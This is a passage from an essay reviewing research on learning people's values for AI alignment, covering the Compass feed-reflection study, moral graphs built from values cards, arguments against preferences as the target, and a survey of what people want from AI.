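A single session also can't show whether people would keep their settings up to date. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested a browser extension that prompts people to reflect while they watch YouTube Shorts. A user might tell it to show more science facts and fewer video game clips. The extension sometimes asks whether a borderline video fits one of her requests, suggests a new request when she dislikes something, and summarises what she has been watching.

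It then changes the feed by removing or inserting videos. If fewer than 6% of recent videos match a topic she asked for, it also watches and likes such videos in a background tab, so that YouTube recommends more of them. This is an ingenious way to get a stated preference into a system that learns mainly from behaviour, but YouTube's record of her behaviour then includes choices she never made.

Eight people used Compass for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days, and seven used a version without the prompts:

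| Average per person | Compass | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions to their requests | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Share of videos on topics they wanted | 49% | 20% |
| Share of watch time spent on those topics | 59% | 21% |

One person in the second group forgot the system existed. The prompts clearly made people more likely to revise their requests. Compass users also felt more in control of their feeds, but they were not significantly more likely to say their time was well spent. A study of 15 people could have detected only a large difference.

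Most requests were about topics, such as Beatles history or New York restaurants. Barua and colleagues noted that people seldom reflected on broader matters, such as compulsive use. The woman with the social media feed could use Compass to find much better videos and still be watching them at one in the morning.

### Values and the reasons for them

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to collect people's reasons for wanting things, which a list of topics doesn't record. They define a value as a criterion people use when they choose, provided it isn't just a means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend might check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for a good talk. Only the second criterion is a value in this sense.

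They tested the method on 500 people sampled to represent the American population, in a trial that OpenAI funded, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*. Participants considered three divisive situations, including one in which a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion asks a chatbot what to do. The process had three steps:

1. A chatbot interviewed each participant about what a good answer should pay attention to, and summarised the result on a "values card". One card was about helping the girl find people with more life experience.
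2. Participants compared pairs of cards and judged which value was wiser in that situation.
3. The researchers combined these judgments into a "moral graph", in which arrows lead from each card to the ones people judged wiser.

About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not ranked highest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked near the top, although nobody had designated these women as experts. These results are encouraging on a divisive subject, but Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph for future work, so participants were judging the process and not a chatbot's answers.

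The method may also produce agreement by leaving out part of the disagreement, since it filters out slogans and policy positions. Some participants began by saying that the chatbot should tell the girl not to have an abortion because of what the Bible says, and ended up with values such as helping her talk to mentors or connect the choice to her own faith. Those values may be what they really cared about. But someone may sincerely believe that preventing the abortion matters most, and a card about mentors leaves that belief out. A defender could reply that a chatbot can advise the girl well without settling whether abortion is wrong, and most participants seem to have been content with that.

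*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), by a larger group that includes all three researchers, argues for structured descriptions of this kind, which it calls "thick models of value". A ranking alone can show that a man puts his career before his relationships, but not whether he is ambitious or under pressure from his family. Knowing people's reasons should also help a system deal with new situations. If it knows that a woman wants to be healthy so that she can be there for her children, it can infer that she wouldn't want a training plan that takes up every weekend.

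Edelman and colleagues also object that written principles don't record how aims such as helpfulness and learning relate to each other, so a model may apply them inconsistently. They acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations. The case for it so far rests more on the faults of the alternatives than on results.

### Should preferences be the target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that better measurement won't solve the problem, because preferences are the wrong target. The practice it criticises is common. Of the 94 papers Smart and colleagues reviewed, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values and 79% never defined values.

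Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so their preferences change with the situation. A system that aims to satisfy them then has to decide which ones count. They also argue that some values may not fit on a single scale. Suppose a woman can't decide between a job abroad and staying near her elderly father. If the two options had equal utility, an extra $100 a year would make her choose the job. It probably wouldn't, so she isn't indifferent, and no utility function describes her attitude. Like Gabriel, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that rational preferences can still be cruel.

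They propose that an AI system should instead meet standards that suit its role, negotiated and agreed on by everyone with a stake. A general assistant would have different standards from a system that marks exams. If users, parents, video makers and a social media company negotiated standards for a feed, they might agree that it must stop when a user reaches a limit she set. The company could then follow that rule without deciding whether the woman's preference at eight in the evening or at midnight is her real one. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec already set standards for an assistant's role, but the companies wrote them without needing the agreement of everyone affected.

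People who favour learning from preferences can reply that these objections apply only to crude versions of their view. They can exclude choices made in misleading circumstances, correct for false beliefs, or give weight to what people want to want. They can also stop requiring that everyone be able to rank every option, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues include incomplete rankings among their own alternatives. Edelman and colleagues object that such repairs rely on outside judgments, for example about which circumstances are misleading. That is true, but negotiating standards for a role requires similar judgments.

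A stronger reply is that the alternative relies on preferences too. To find out whether people accept a standard, somebody has to ask which standard they would rather live with, and calling one values card wiser than another also ranks them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that judging what everybody could accept is different from reporting what one wants, just as a juror's verdict is different from what the juror wants to happen to the defendant. This seems right, and it means that developers should ask people what everybody could accept instead of what they want.

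The preference-based view is more convincing when a choice affects only the user. If she has thought about how she wants to spend her evenings, it is hard to see why video makers or parents should help decide. Agreed standards are more useful when a system affects other people, or when the company can profit from a user's mistakes.

### What people ask for in their own words

Surveys offer some evidence on whether people could agree on such standards. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries wrote, in a few sentences each, about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%.

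People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted all sides of a question so that they could make up their own minds, and others wanted the consensus of experts. A few wanted facts that were unpopular or politically incorrect. On two other subjects, people disagreed openly:

| Subject | Mentioned it | Of those, in favour | Mixed | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like behaviour | 15% | 57% | 10% | 33% |
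| Limits on what the AI will discuss or do | 11% | 65% | 11% | 23% |

Many answers also included conditions. One person wrote that an AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". If that person chose a plain answer over a warm one, a reward model would learn to prefer plain answers, but not that the user could ask for a warm one. A standard for assistants could include the condition and satisfy both people who prefer plain answers and people who prefer warm ones.

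The disagreement about truth is harder to resolve. In one conversation that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined, a user asked whether Covid vaccines were safe and dismissed accurate answers as propaganda. No standard of truthfulness is likely to satisfy both that user and someone who wants expert consensus. People who ask for the truth also can't always recognise it. In a sample of 50 conversations, nine of the 12 answers that made factual claims contained an error, and in two cases the user picked the answer with the most errors.

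These answers averaged 40 words and reflect whatever came to mind, so they are not fully considered values. Respondents may also have left out features they took for granted, and the two people who classified a sample of the answers agreed only moderately on which values the answers expressed. Open-ended answers are therefore better for finding out what to ask about than for deciding how much weight to give each value.

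### The price of reflection

A system for learning considered values has to trade depth against effort. The Waterloo dialogue took 15 minutes to explore what one person meant by one word in a world of apples and orchards. Compass required much less effort at a time, but it learned mostly about topics. The evidence for both comes from fewer than 50 people, nearly all connected to a university. The trials of value-ranked feeds and the moral graph were larger, but all their participants were Americans.

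People may also describe the person they would like to be. When Jahanbakhsh's participants set all 19 sliders, their feeds gained much more content about concern for others than about personal success. They may have wanted such a feed, but they didn't have to keep using it. Asking which of two values is wiser invites flattering answers too. Researchers could give people the new feed for a month and let them switch back whenever they liked. Keeping it would be good evidence that they had meant what they said, but switching back would be harder to interpret, since the old feed might just be more tempting.

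The most serious difficulty is that the system helps produce the evidence it learns from. It suggests features a person might care about, drafts her requests or writes her values card, and then treats her acceptance as proof of what she values. Edelman and colleagues warn that developers can mistake a model's suggestions for the user's own preferences. Their warning concerns systems that store values as plain text, but it also applies to the moral graph, because a language model conducts the interviews. People in the choice-blindness experiments defended answers they had never given, so a participant's approval of her card doesn't prove that it describes her values.

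Researchers could measure this influence by randomly assigning people to interviewers that make different suggestions. If similar people came away with different values, the interviewers must have supplied some of them. A week later, the researchers could show each person both kinds of card, without saying which came from her own interview, and ask which she still agreed with.
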